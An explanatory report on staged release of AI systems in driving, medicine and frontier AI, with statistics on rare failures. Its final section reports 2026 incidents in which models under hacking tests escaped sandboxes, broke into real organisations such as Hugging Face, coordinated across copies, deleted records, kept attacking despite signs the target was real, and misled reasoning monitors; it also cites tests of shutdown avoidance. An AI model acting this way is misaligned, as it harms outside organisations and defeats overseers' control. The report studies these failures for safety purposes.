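# What keeping an AI system in research status protects against

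## What research status means in driving, medicine and frontier AI

Research status is any arrangement that keeps an AI system out of general use, whether a law or contract requires it or the developer chooses to wait. For example, a robotaxi company puts an employee behind the wheel for the early miles, a hospital runs a diagnostic program in the background before any doctor acts on its results, and an AI laboratory gives a new language model to its own staff and then to a few chosen customers. Each of these steps is a stage, with its own limits on who uses the system, where, and under what supervision. The stages end in wide deployment, when any customer, patient or rider can use the system without the developer having picked them.

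The law defines research status much more closely in some fields than in others. California requires robotaxi companies to get a permit for each step from testing to commercial service. US law regulates studies of medical devices on patients and prescribes wording for the devices' labels. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier AI, mostly decide for themselves what the steps are and what to call them.

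### Driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. It must complete a minimum mileage at each phase.

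A drivered testing permit covers early testing. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's testing rules, requires a safety driver to sit in the driver's seat, watch both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. The driver works for the company or acts on its behalf. Before testing on public roads, the company must test the vehicle under controlled conditions that imitate its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not take money for the ride. A driverless testing permit keeps the ban on fares but does not require anyone in the driver's seat. Staff in a remote centre may still send the car guidance, and the company must tell the DMV how the communication link works and how much delay it has.

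The last permit is for deployment. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation by members of the public, or operation for sale, lease or paid transport, outside a testing programme. So the legal line between research and general use depends on who operates the car and whether anyone pays. The definition doesn't include fleet size, so testing can be very large. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026).

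Far fewer companies hold the later permits than the early one. In the permit lists that California DMV (2026) published in the autumn, 26 companies could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and four could deploy. A company whose car always needs a human in the driver's seat can skip the driverless testing permit, because the rules accept miles driven under the drivered permit. Mercedes-Benz, for example, holds no driverless testing permit but may deploy a system for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles an hour. Deployment permits still carry many limits. Nuro's covers two counties, in fair weather, at 25 to 35 miles an hour.

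Carrying passengers takes a further permission from a different regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling before that commission, explains that a company with a DMV permit must also apply for a charter carrier's permit. The commission runs two pilot programmes and two deployment programmes, in each case one with a driver in the car and one without. Its approval can come long after the DMV's. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the commission approved Waymo's expansion across much of California in August 2026, and that the DMV had approved the same areas the year before. Waymo then said it would not launch in all of them immediately, in effect adding a stage of its own.

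### Medicine

A medical AI system is usually tested first on stored records, where its output can't affect patients. A hospital may then run a silent trial, in which the system works on live or recent cases but nobody acts on its output. Clinicians see the output in later studies. The developer then seeks permission to sell the system, and a hospital group often pilots it at a few sites before adopting it everywhere.

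In the United States, device studies on patients fall under Part 812 of the federal device regulations. Its main provision, the investigational device exemption, lets a company ship a device for a study before it can lawfully sell it. A study that poses a significant risk to patients needs approval from both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics committee called an institutional review board. A lower-risk study generally needs only the board's approval. Software counts as a device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat, with some exceptions for programs that only support a clinician's own judgement. The threshold for a study is low, since the FDA's guidance on inspecting diagnostic devices describes an investigation as research on one or more subjects to determine whether a device is safe or effective.

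People often confuse the two labels that go with these rules. Both are for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue. Software that reads a chest scan is not an in vitro diagnostic, though its developers sometimes use the same wording.

"For research use only" marks a product still in the laboratory phase. According to an older FDA document, the label must also say "Not for use in diagnostic procedures", and the product may be used only in preclinical or nonclinical settings. Nobody may use it to assess a patient's condition, even if an established test confirms the result. "For investigational use only" marks a product that has reached a clinical study but is exempt from the requirements of Part 812. Its label must also say that the product's performance characteristics "have not been established", and the maker may not describe it as safe or effective, because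 only the FDA may make that judgement.

Clinicians may still rely on a test for diagnosis when it is labeled for research only. In a November 2013 notice, the FDA warned that diagnostic use of research and investigational products may mislead clinicians and seriously harm patients who do not know that their diagnosis rests on one. The agency also reminded manufacturers that the label must match the product's intended use. A research-only label therefore does not legally protect a company that sells a test to clinics for diagnosis. *RUO vs IUO vs IVD Labeling* (Chen, 2026) lists FDA warning letters to Agena Bioscience in 2024 and DRG Instruments in 2025 over the marketing of products with this label.

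### Frontier AI

A frontier model commonly passes through three stages. In internal use, the developer's staff work with the model, often on the company's own software and research. In a limited preview, the developer gives chosen users access before general release, or instead of it. In general release, the developer lets anyone sign up to use the model through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for download.

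No permit separates these stages, and there is little settled professional practice to take its place. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards address narrow systems and predate general-purpose models, and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but the exemption depends on how the developer uses the system, whatever the developer calls it.

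The meaning of "staged release" has changed. In 2019 OpenAI used the term for publishing four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, from smallest to largest over nine months, while watching for problems between releases. The phrase now tends to mean opening a finished model to a small group first, or adding features such as fine-tuning (further training by the customer) later. Readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether a company is limiting capability by publishing a smaller model or limiting access to a finished one.

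"Research preview" is a looser term still, because no statute or regulation defines it. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, it wrote that "during the research preview, usage of ChatGPT is free" and invited readers to try it online. OpenAI did not explain what made the release a preview or what would end the preview. A million people had signed up within about a week, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

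Other companies chose differently. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had decided against releasing its chatbot Sparrow for security reasons, and Google was rolling out LaMDA in a test environment. The three chatbots were at different stages in the same month, and each company had chosen the stage itself. In practice, ChatGPT was already widely deployed, since OpenAI did not select its users. If it had been a self-driving car, California would have required a deployment permit, because members of the public were operating it.

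None of this makes the label dishonest, since OpenAI did want to do research with the model, and the announcement listed its known weaknesses at some length. But you can't tell from the label alone how many people a failure could reach.

### Four things a stage can do

A stage may provide any of four protections. Stages provide some without the others more often than the word "research" suggests, so it helps to ask which ones a given stage provides.

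A stage can limit the number of people exposed. If a fault injures one user in a thousand, a trial with two hundred users will probably injure nobody, and a release to a million will injure about a thousand. But for the same reason, the developer will probably not see the fault in the small trial.

A stage can add supervision by placing someone where they can catch an error before it does damage, such as a safety driver or a radiologist who reads every scan regardless of what the software found. How much protection this gives depends on how attentive that person is and whether they have time to act.

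Research status can also protect people by lowering their reliance on the system. The system may be just as widely available and just as often wrong, but people treat its output as provisional and check it. The research-only label on a laboratory test is meant to work this way, and so is a chatbot maker's list of known weaknesses. This protection fails when people stop reading the warning or never believed it.

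Finally, a stage can give people time to learn or prepare. The developer can find and fix faults. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI hoped for feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of". Meanwhile, a fire department can work out how to move a stalled robotaxi, and a hospital can train its staff. This is the easiest of the four to claim and the hardest to check, because a delay protects people only if someone uses the time.

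A stage of testing can provide one of these protections without another. The robotaxi company WeRide, for example, holds both of California's testing permits. The California DMV lets it test with a safety driver on any public road in the state, so the cars are supervised but can be tested in any community. Without a safety driver, it may test only in San Jose and Santa Clara, by day, in weather no worse than light rain, and at up to 50 miles an hour. Giving up the supervisor in the car in return for a smaller area may well be a sensible trade, but the two permits protect the public in different ways.

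### Eight classes of failure

Whether a stage reveals a failure depends mostly on the conditions under which the failure appears. Some failures appear within a few days of normal use, while others require millions of miles, an attacker, or several years. Grouping failures by these conditions gives eight classes.

*Frequent faults in familiar conditions* show up often enough in ordinary use that a modest test will catch them. OpenAI knew of several when it launched ChatGPT. The model gave plausible but wrong answers, and it could fail a question in one wording but answer it correctly in another.

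*Rare faults* also occur in ordinary conditions, but so seldom that a tester needs a lot of exposure to see one. Exposure here means the amount of use in which the fault could have occurred, counted in miles, patients or conversations.

*Faults in unfamiliar conditions* appear when the system encounters something its testing didn't cover, such as a city with different road markings or a scanner from another manufacturer. Unlike rare faults, they can't be found through more of the same use. A company could drive another million miles in Phoenix without learning how its cars handle snow. The California DMV asks applicants to explain how their testing covers both known and unknown unsafe scenarios, and the unknown ones are harder to cover.

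*Faults in how people and system work together* can occur even when the machine performs as specified. For example, a test driver may take over too late, a nurse may dismiss the fortieth alert of the shift, or a doctor may drop a correct diagnosis because the software disagreed. Testing the software alone will not reveal these faults, because they lie partly in the person's response.

*Misuse and attack* involve someone acting deliberately, such as a passenger interfering with the car, a criminal targeting the company's servers, or a user seeking a chatbot's help with a crime. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. California's rules require a company to address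 cybersecurity from its earliest road tests, but they require a plan for misuse by passengers and other users only once the safety driver is gone.

*Shared faults* are present in every copy of a system, so one trigger can make many copies fail together. The cars in a robotaxi fleet commonly run the same software, and a chatbot runs the same software in thousands of conversations at once. One robotaxi stuck in a traffic lane needs a tow truck, but two hundred that get stuck in the same minute can block a city's ambulances, even though the fault in each car is no worse. A small fleet may well reveal the fault but give little idea of the damage it could do in a large one.

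*Slow changes in users and institutions* depend more on time than on exposure, and they can happen even if the system hasn't changed since it passed its tests. Radiologists who always use software may lose some skill at reading scans without it. A hospital may cut its second reader. Pedestrians may learn that robotaxis always yield and start stepping out in front of them.

*Harm done by the system during research* differs from the others because it arises from the research itself. A test car can hit a cyclist, and a model being tested inside a laboratory can damage computers outside it. Before a company can test self-driving cars on public roads, the California DMV requires it to prove that it could pay five million dollars in damages.

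Real accidents often fall into more than one of these classes. Suppose a test car fails to recognise an overturned lorry, and the safety driver, bored after months without incident, looks up too late. That is a fault in unfamiliar conditions, a fault in how people and the system work together, and harm done during research. An investigator would want to list all three, because adding overturned lorries to the simulator wouldn't keep safety drivers alert.

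## How much use it takes to see a rare failure

A small trial will probably miss a rare fault, so a system with a clean test record may still fail at some rate. How high that rate could be depends on how much the system was used in testing. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum use a stage needs before an absence of failures means much.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

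(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", if there are no failures in n uses, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, we can be 95% confident that the rate of bad reactions is below about one in 500.

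The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the system is safe. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the true rate may be a thousand times lower and a clean run would look the same.

The calculation still works if the system fails during the test, but it takes more uses to establish the same upper limit on the failure rate. With one failure the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3.

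### Three worked examples

In July 2026, Tesla's vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Dividing 380,000 by three gives an upper bound of one notable incident per 127,000 miles. For human drivers, police recorded about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one per 300,000 miles, according to national figures for 2022 that Waymo cites. So even if "notable" means serious enough for a police report, Tesla's record can't rule out a crash rate more than twice the human average. An average human driver would have nearly a 30% chance of covering the same distance without a police-reported crash.

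And Elluswamy did not define "notable". He said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Crash statistics for human drivers would include such incidents if the police recorded them. The definition used can change a record a great deal. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reviewed 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation switched on and that companies had reported to the federal regulator. It estimated in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police.

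The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* put the service's paid mileage at 2.5 million, including the 380,000 miles driven without a safety monitor in the car. The supervised miles can't simply be added to the 380,000, because a monitor may prevent the failures the test is meant to detect.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The distance is three divided by the death rate, so at the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles it falls to 250 million miles. In the report, the equivalent distances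 for reported injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths, were only 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving alone before release. Their estimates in years soon became outdated because fleets grew. Koopman made a similar estimate in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. At that pace, Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show parity with human drivers. Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles, but it did so by opening the service to the public in one city after another, and the testing was supposed to come before that deployment.

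Conversations accumulate faster than miles, but the failures that matter can be even rarer. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations. In a preview with a million conversations, the developer has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure even once. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 30 million conversations. If the chatbot is then released to the general public and has 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

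These figures also assume that somebody notices the failure. People notice a crash, but a harmful answer may never reach anyone except the user who asked for it. If the developer's filters catch one such answer in ten, the developer needs 300 million conversations to have the same 95% chance of finding out.

### Why beating human drivers takes longer

A test run with no failures can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. To show that the system is better than people, a tester usually has to distinguish its failure rate from theirs, and the number of failures varies by chance.

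Kalra and Paddock supposed that driverless cars kill 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A test would need 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing this difference with 95% confidence, and 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the driverless cars about 99. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, roughly 10 here, so a gap of 25 is larger than chance would usually produce. Over a tenth of the distance, the expected counts are 12 and 10, which are too close to show whether the driverless cars were safer or just lucky.

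The formula behind the 11 billion is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

where h is the human rate and r is the system's. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. Because the formula squares the gap between the rates, a small improvement is extremely expensive to prove. For a 5% improvement the distance is 215 billion miles. Merely measuring the death rate to within 20%, with no comparison at all, takes 8.8 billion, because the tester has to observe about 96 deaths.

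Kalra and Paddock point out that even these distances are optimistic, because the formula treats the death rate for human drivers as exactly known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Large improvements are much cheaper to prove. If a system killed 80% fewer people than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing that it was safer. (The formula above is unreliable when the expected number of deaths is this small, so that figure comes from an exact count.)

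### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo published its latest safety figures in September 2026. Through June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
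|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | No separate figure | – | Too few miles |

Waymo has driven enough miles to settle the first three comparisons for the places and years those miles cover. At the benchmark rate, about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death would have been expected over this distance. Waymo had about three, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

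Waymo writes that it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it counts them only within the wider categories. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just satisfy the rule of three. Driverless cars as a group no longer have that record, because the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless vehicle happened in San Francisco in January 2025, as Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would pass 580 million around the end of 2027, which would probably be enough to detect the difference if its cars really do kill 80% fewer people.

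The low rate of serious injuries is a reason to expect few deaths, though it can't rule out a rare fault that kills whenever it occurs. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these simulations recreate deaths caused by human driving, they don't cover new mistakes that only the software would make.

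Dividing the record into smaller parts soon leaves too few crashes in each to draw firm conclusions. Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 for the benchmark, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and none of the five cities it covers gets much snow.

Waymo supplied the data and chose the methods, so an outside check is valuable. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small, so this is weak evidence either way.

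IIHS could not do the same for other companies because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Such a comparison has to count the same thing on both sides. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and a company's log counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Comparing that log with the national rate of crashes, instead of crashed vehicles, would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

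### When the rule of three misleads

The rule assumes that the uses are independent and resemble future uses, and that the system stays the same throughout. A stage rarely meets all of these conditions, and when it doesn't, the bound is usually too optimistic.

Suppose 10,000 people hold a million conversations with a preview model, and whether a certain failure occurs depends on the person, perhaps on the language they write in. The preview has in effect tested 10,000 cases. If nothing goes wrong, the developer can say that the failure affects fewer than about one person in 3,300. That is a much weaker claim than the one in 330,000 that a million independent conversations would support. Similarly, a hundred robotaxis with identical software passing the same junction on the same dry afternoon are closer to one test than to a hundred.

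A bound also applies only to the mix of cases that produced it. The Standard reported that Tesla often limited its robotaxi service to outlying areas, so its miles are weaker evidence about safety in busy city centres. In medicine, even a large sample may include few patients of a particular kind. If software reads 3,000 scans without a serious error, the bound is one in a thousand. But if only 30 of the patients were children, the bound for children is about one in ten, and a children's hospital should use that figure.

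Testing can also overstate the failure rate when testers seek out hard cases. A car tested at the worst junctions in the city may do better in ordinary service.

Strictly, every software update restarts the count of miles, but a company that discarded its old miles after each release would never have enough. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller portions would weaken the statistics and that researchers commonly pool data for other safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for judging how the company's cars have performed so far, but it gives weaker evidence about a version installed last week, because a new fault could be present in every car and barely change an average built up over years.

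### Many rare faults at once

The arithmetic so far is for a single kind of failure with one rate. But a complex system can have many different faults that testers would each seldom see but that together make up much of the danger, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

Two imaginary robotaxis each fail once every 10,000 miles. The first has a single fault, while the second has a thousand, each of which appears once in 10 million miles. Both companies drive a million miles, see about a hundred failures, and repair every fault they have seen. The first company's car is now free of faults. The second company has made far more repairs, fixing about 95 faults, but its car's failure rate has fallen by only about 10%, to about once every 11,000 miles.

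The two companies can tell which situation they are in by looking at how often each fault recurred. In the first log, the same fault appears a hundred times. In the second, nearly every fault appears once. Good-Turing estimation turns this observation into a number. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen is approximately

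(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of observations)

This works because a randomly chosen entry is new relative to the rest of the log exactly when it is the only one of its kind. So the share of one-off entries measures how often an observation from this source is new, given everything else in the log.

In the second company's log, about 90 of the hundred failures came from faults that appeared only once, so the next failure has about a 90% chance of being new. Dividing those 90 by the million miles gives the rate of new failures, about one in 11,000 miles, which matches the failure rate that remains after the repairs. When a developer says it has fixed every known fault, a tester can therefore judge the stage better by asking how many of those faults appeared only once.

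The estimate depends on how people sort failures into kinds. An engineer who files every odd event under "perception error" will have no one-offs and a falsely reassuring result. Like the rule of three, the estimate requires representative exposure. It also doesn't indicate whether the next new failure will be a scraped bumper or a death. When there are no one-offs, the estimate is zero, which is implausibly low, so a bound like 3/n is safer.

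### Forecasting from small samples

A developer may need to know about a failure that hasn't happened in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from near misses. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might get a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers measured the chance of a harmful answer for each prompt and called it the elicitation probability. This lets them distinguish between prompts that the model refused in testing, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in a hundred is much closer to causing a failure than one that gets it one time in a billion.

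The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale among the highest scores. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extended it to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

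For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions. The researchers fitted their line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings, the average error was larger, about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low can lead a developer to release a system too early.

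The method also worked, though less precisely, on prompts not designed as attacks. The researchers tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose options that gave it more power or prevented its shutdown. When no instruction in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently when it can write or act freely.

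Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain. A tester who looks only for a prompt that reliably produces harmful answers would miss this risk.

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test sample. A popular model handles billions of queries a day, so a developer starting from a thousand prompts would have to extend the line at least a thousand times further than the experiments did. The researchers expect the trend to hold at that scale, but they didn't test it. Each line is also based on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it badly.

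They also did not test what happens when the prompts change after release. Attackers adapt to the model, and ordinary users find new purposes for it. OpenAI tries to narrow this gap by simulating deployment before a release. But even with better prompts, the forecasting method would still require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. It can estimate how often a model will give out instructions for a named poison, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure.

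## Harm done while a system is still in the laboratory

A chatbot that only writes text does little harm when it fails in testing, because few people use it at that stage. The arithmetic of rare failures relies on this. But many frontier models now work as agents, which run programs and operate other computers over many steps, and can harm people who have never used them. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations.

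### The incidents of 2026

All the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, which developers run to decide what safeguards a model needs. The model usually gets a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Normally the target is on a closed network with nothing real on it.

In the first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The most capable of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. The models obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. *The Hugging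 Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that copies of the prototype that should have worked separately had also begun exchanging messages and dividing up the work, so the others could soon use a weakness that one copy found.

Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and published the results on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation, among 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. In one incident, a model copied user data from a real company and deleted records. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems downloaded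 and ran.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million records from training and testing, and it found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had also exceeded the Institute's limits twice, and that one of its models had broken into a real website during a misconfigured test at Irregular. On 18 September,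 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a hacking test, having mistakenly treated them as within the test's scope, as Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

The testers found out in very different ways.

| Test | Internet access | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Blocked, but the models got past the block | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion |
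| Anthropic's, built by Irregular | Open by mistake | Searches of old records, about seven months late for the oldest incident |
| UK AI Security Institute's | Open on purpose | An alert about unusual data transfers, three days into the test |

When Anthropic published its July findings, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a test stayed within its limits.

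How often the behaviour occurred depended heavily on the conditions. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search came from six runs, or about one in 23,500. In the Institute's tests, with the connection open, the rate was about one in five. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the fault is common in circumstances testers had seldom created. Testers might therefore have learned very little about it from another hundred thousand ordinary runs.

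### Testing without the released model's safeguards

The models in these tests lacked protections that the public versions have. A released model typically has classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions, and the developer monitors how people use it. Testers switch these protections off to measure what the model itself can do, because with the classifiers on, a low score might only mean that the classifiers work.

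Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. It checked this more closely in September and found that the hacking classifiers on one released model would have stopped all three original incidents, and that a second set, which blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, would have stopped two. In a similar comparison, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software.

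The unreleased model was more dangerous to the organisations it attacked than the version on sale. Withholding release kept the number of users very low, but this did not protect organisations such as Hugging Face, which were not users. The testers had also removed much of the supervision that would have come with release.

It doesn't follow that the companies should have released the models sooner. A public model has far more users, some of whom work hard to defeat its safeguards, and developers need tests like these to decide how strong the safeguards should be. The companies also assessed their own safeguards afterwards, when they knew what to look for. OpenAI says that its monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it is referring to the monitoring it had by August. By then it had used its investigation to make its monitors better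 at spotting this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

### Faulty test or misaligned model

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic's models had been told to break into something and wrongly told that they couldn't reach anything real. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, took a similar view of the OpenAI case in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

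Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed in the same article. He didn't think the model had developed malicious goals, but he thought hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in August, describing its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Anthropic also changed its mind. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it named both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. Its September assessment gave the evidence. Researchers restarted the models from points partway through the recorded incidents and changed the information in front of them to see whether they acted differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation, stronger signs that the internet was real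 should have stopped it, but they mostly didn't. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the earlier context, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it means a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task.

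The other two models in the July report behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, which suggests that better instructions would have helped. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own after working out that its target was real, and in July Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But in most later reruns, the model kept attacking.

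Anthropic's incidents resulted from both a faulty set-up and the model's behaviour. A properly closed network would have prevented them, as the company says, and a better-behaved model would have stopped at the first clear signs that it had left the exercise. A faulty set-up explains less of what happened at OpenAI, where the network was closed and the models worked to get out, or at the UK Institute, which had opened the connection deliberately.

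Even in those two cases, the design of the test contributed. The Institute told the models which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it didn't tell them what they could do on the open internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in their test, and those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones the copies discussed with each other. A model that keeps working on an impossible task will eventually run out of permitted approaches. But some copies refused to join in, so the task alone didn't force the behaviour.

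The network is much easier to fix than the model. Anthropic searched its training data for a root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. Its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of simulated attempts. That figure is hard to interpret because a model can behave differently when it recognizes that it may be in a test (evaluation awareness). For now, developers should assume, when planning tests, that the model will use any way out it finds.

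### Whether the EU's AI Act covers a test

The European Union's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions.

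A developer can make a good case that these exemptions cover the 2026 incidents, because the incidents happened during tests and OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as placing something on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to a model still in testing.

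The Act defines real-world testing as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This fits a planned field trial better than an accidental escape, so the exception for such testing may not apply, even though Hugging Face's computers were real. The word "solely" limits the exemption in Article 2(6), so a company will find it harder to rely on that exemption if its engineers also use a research model to build commercial products.

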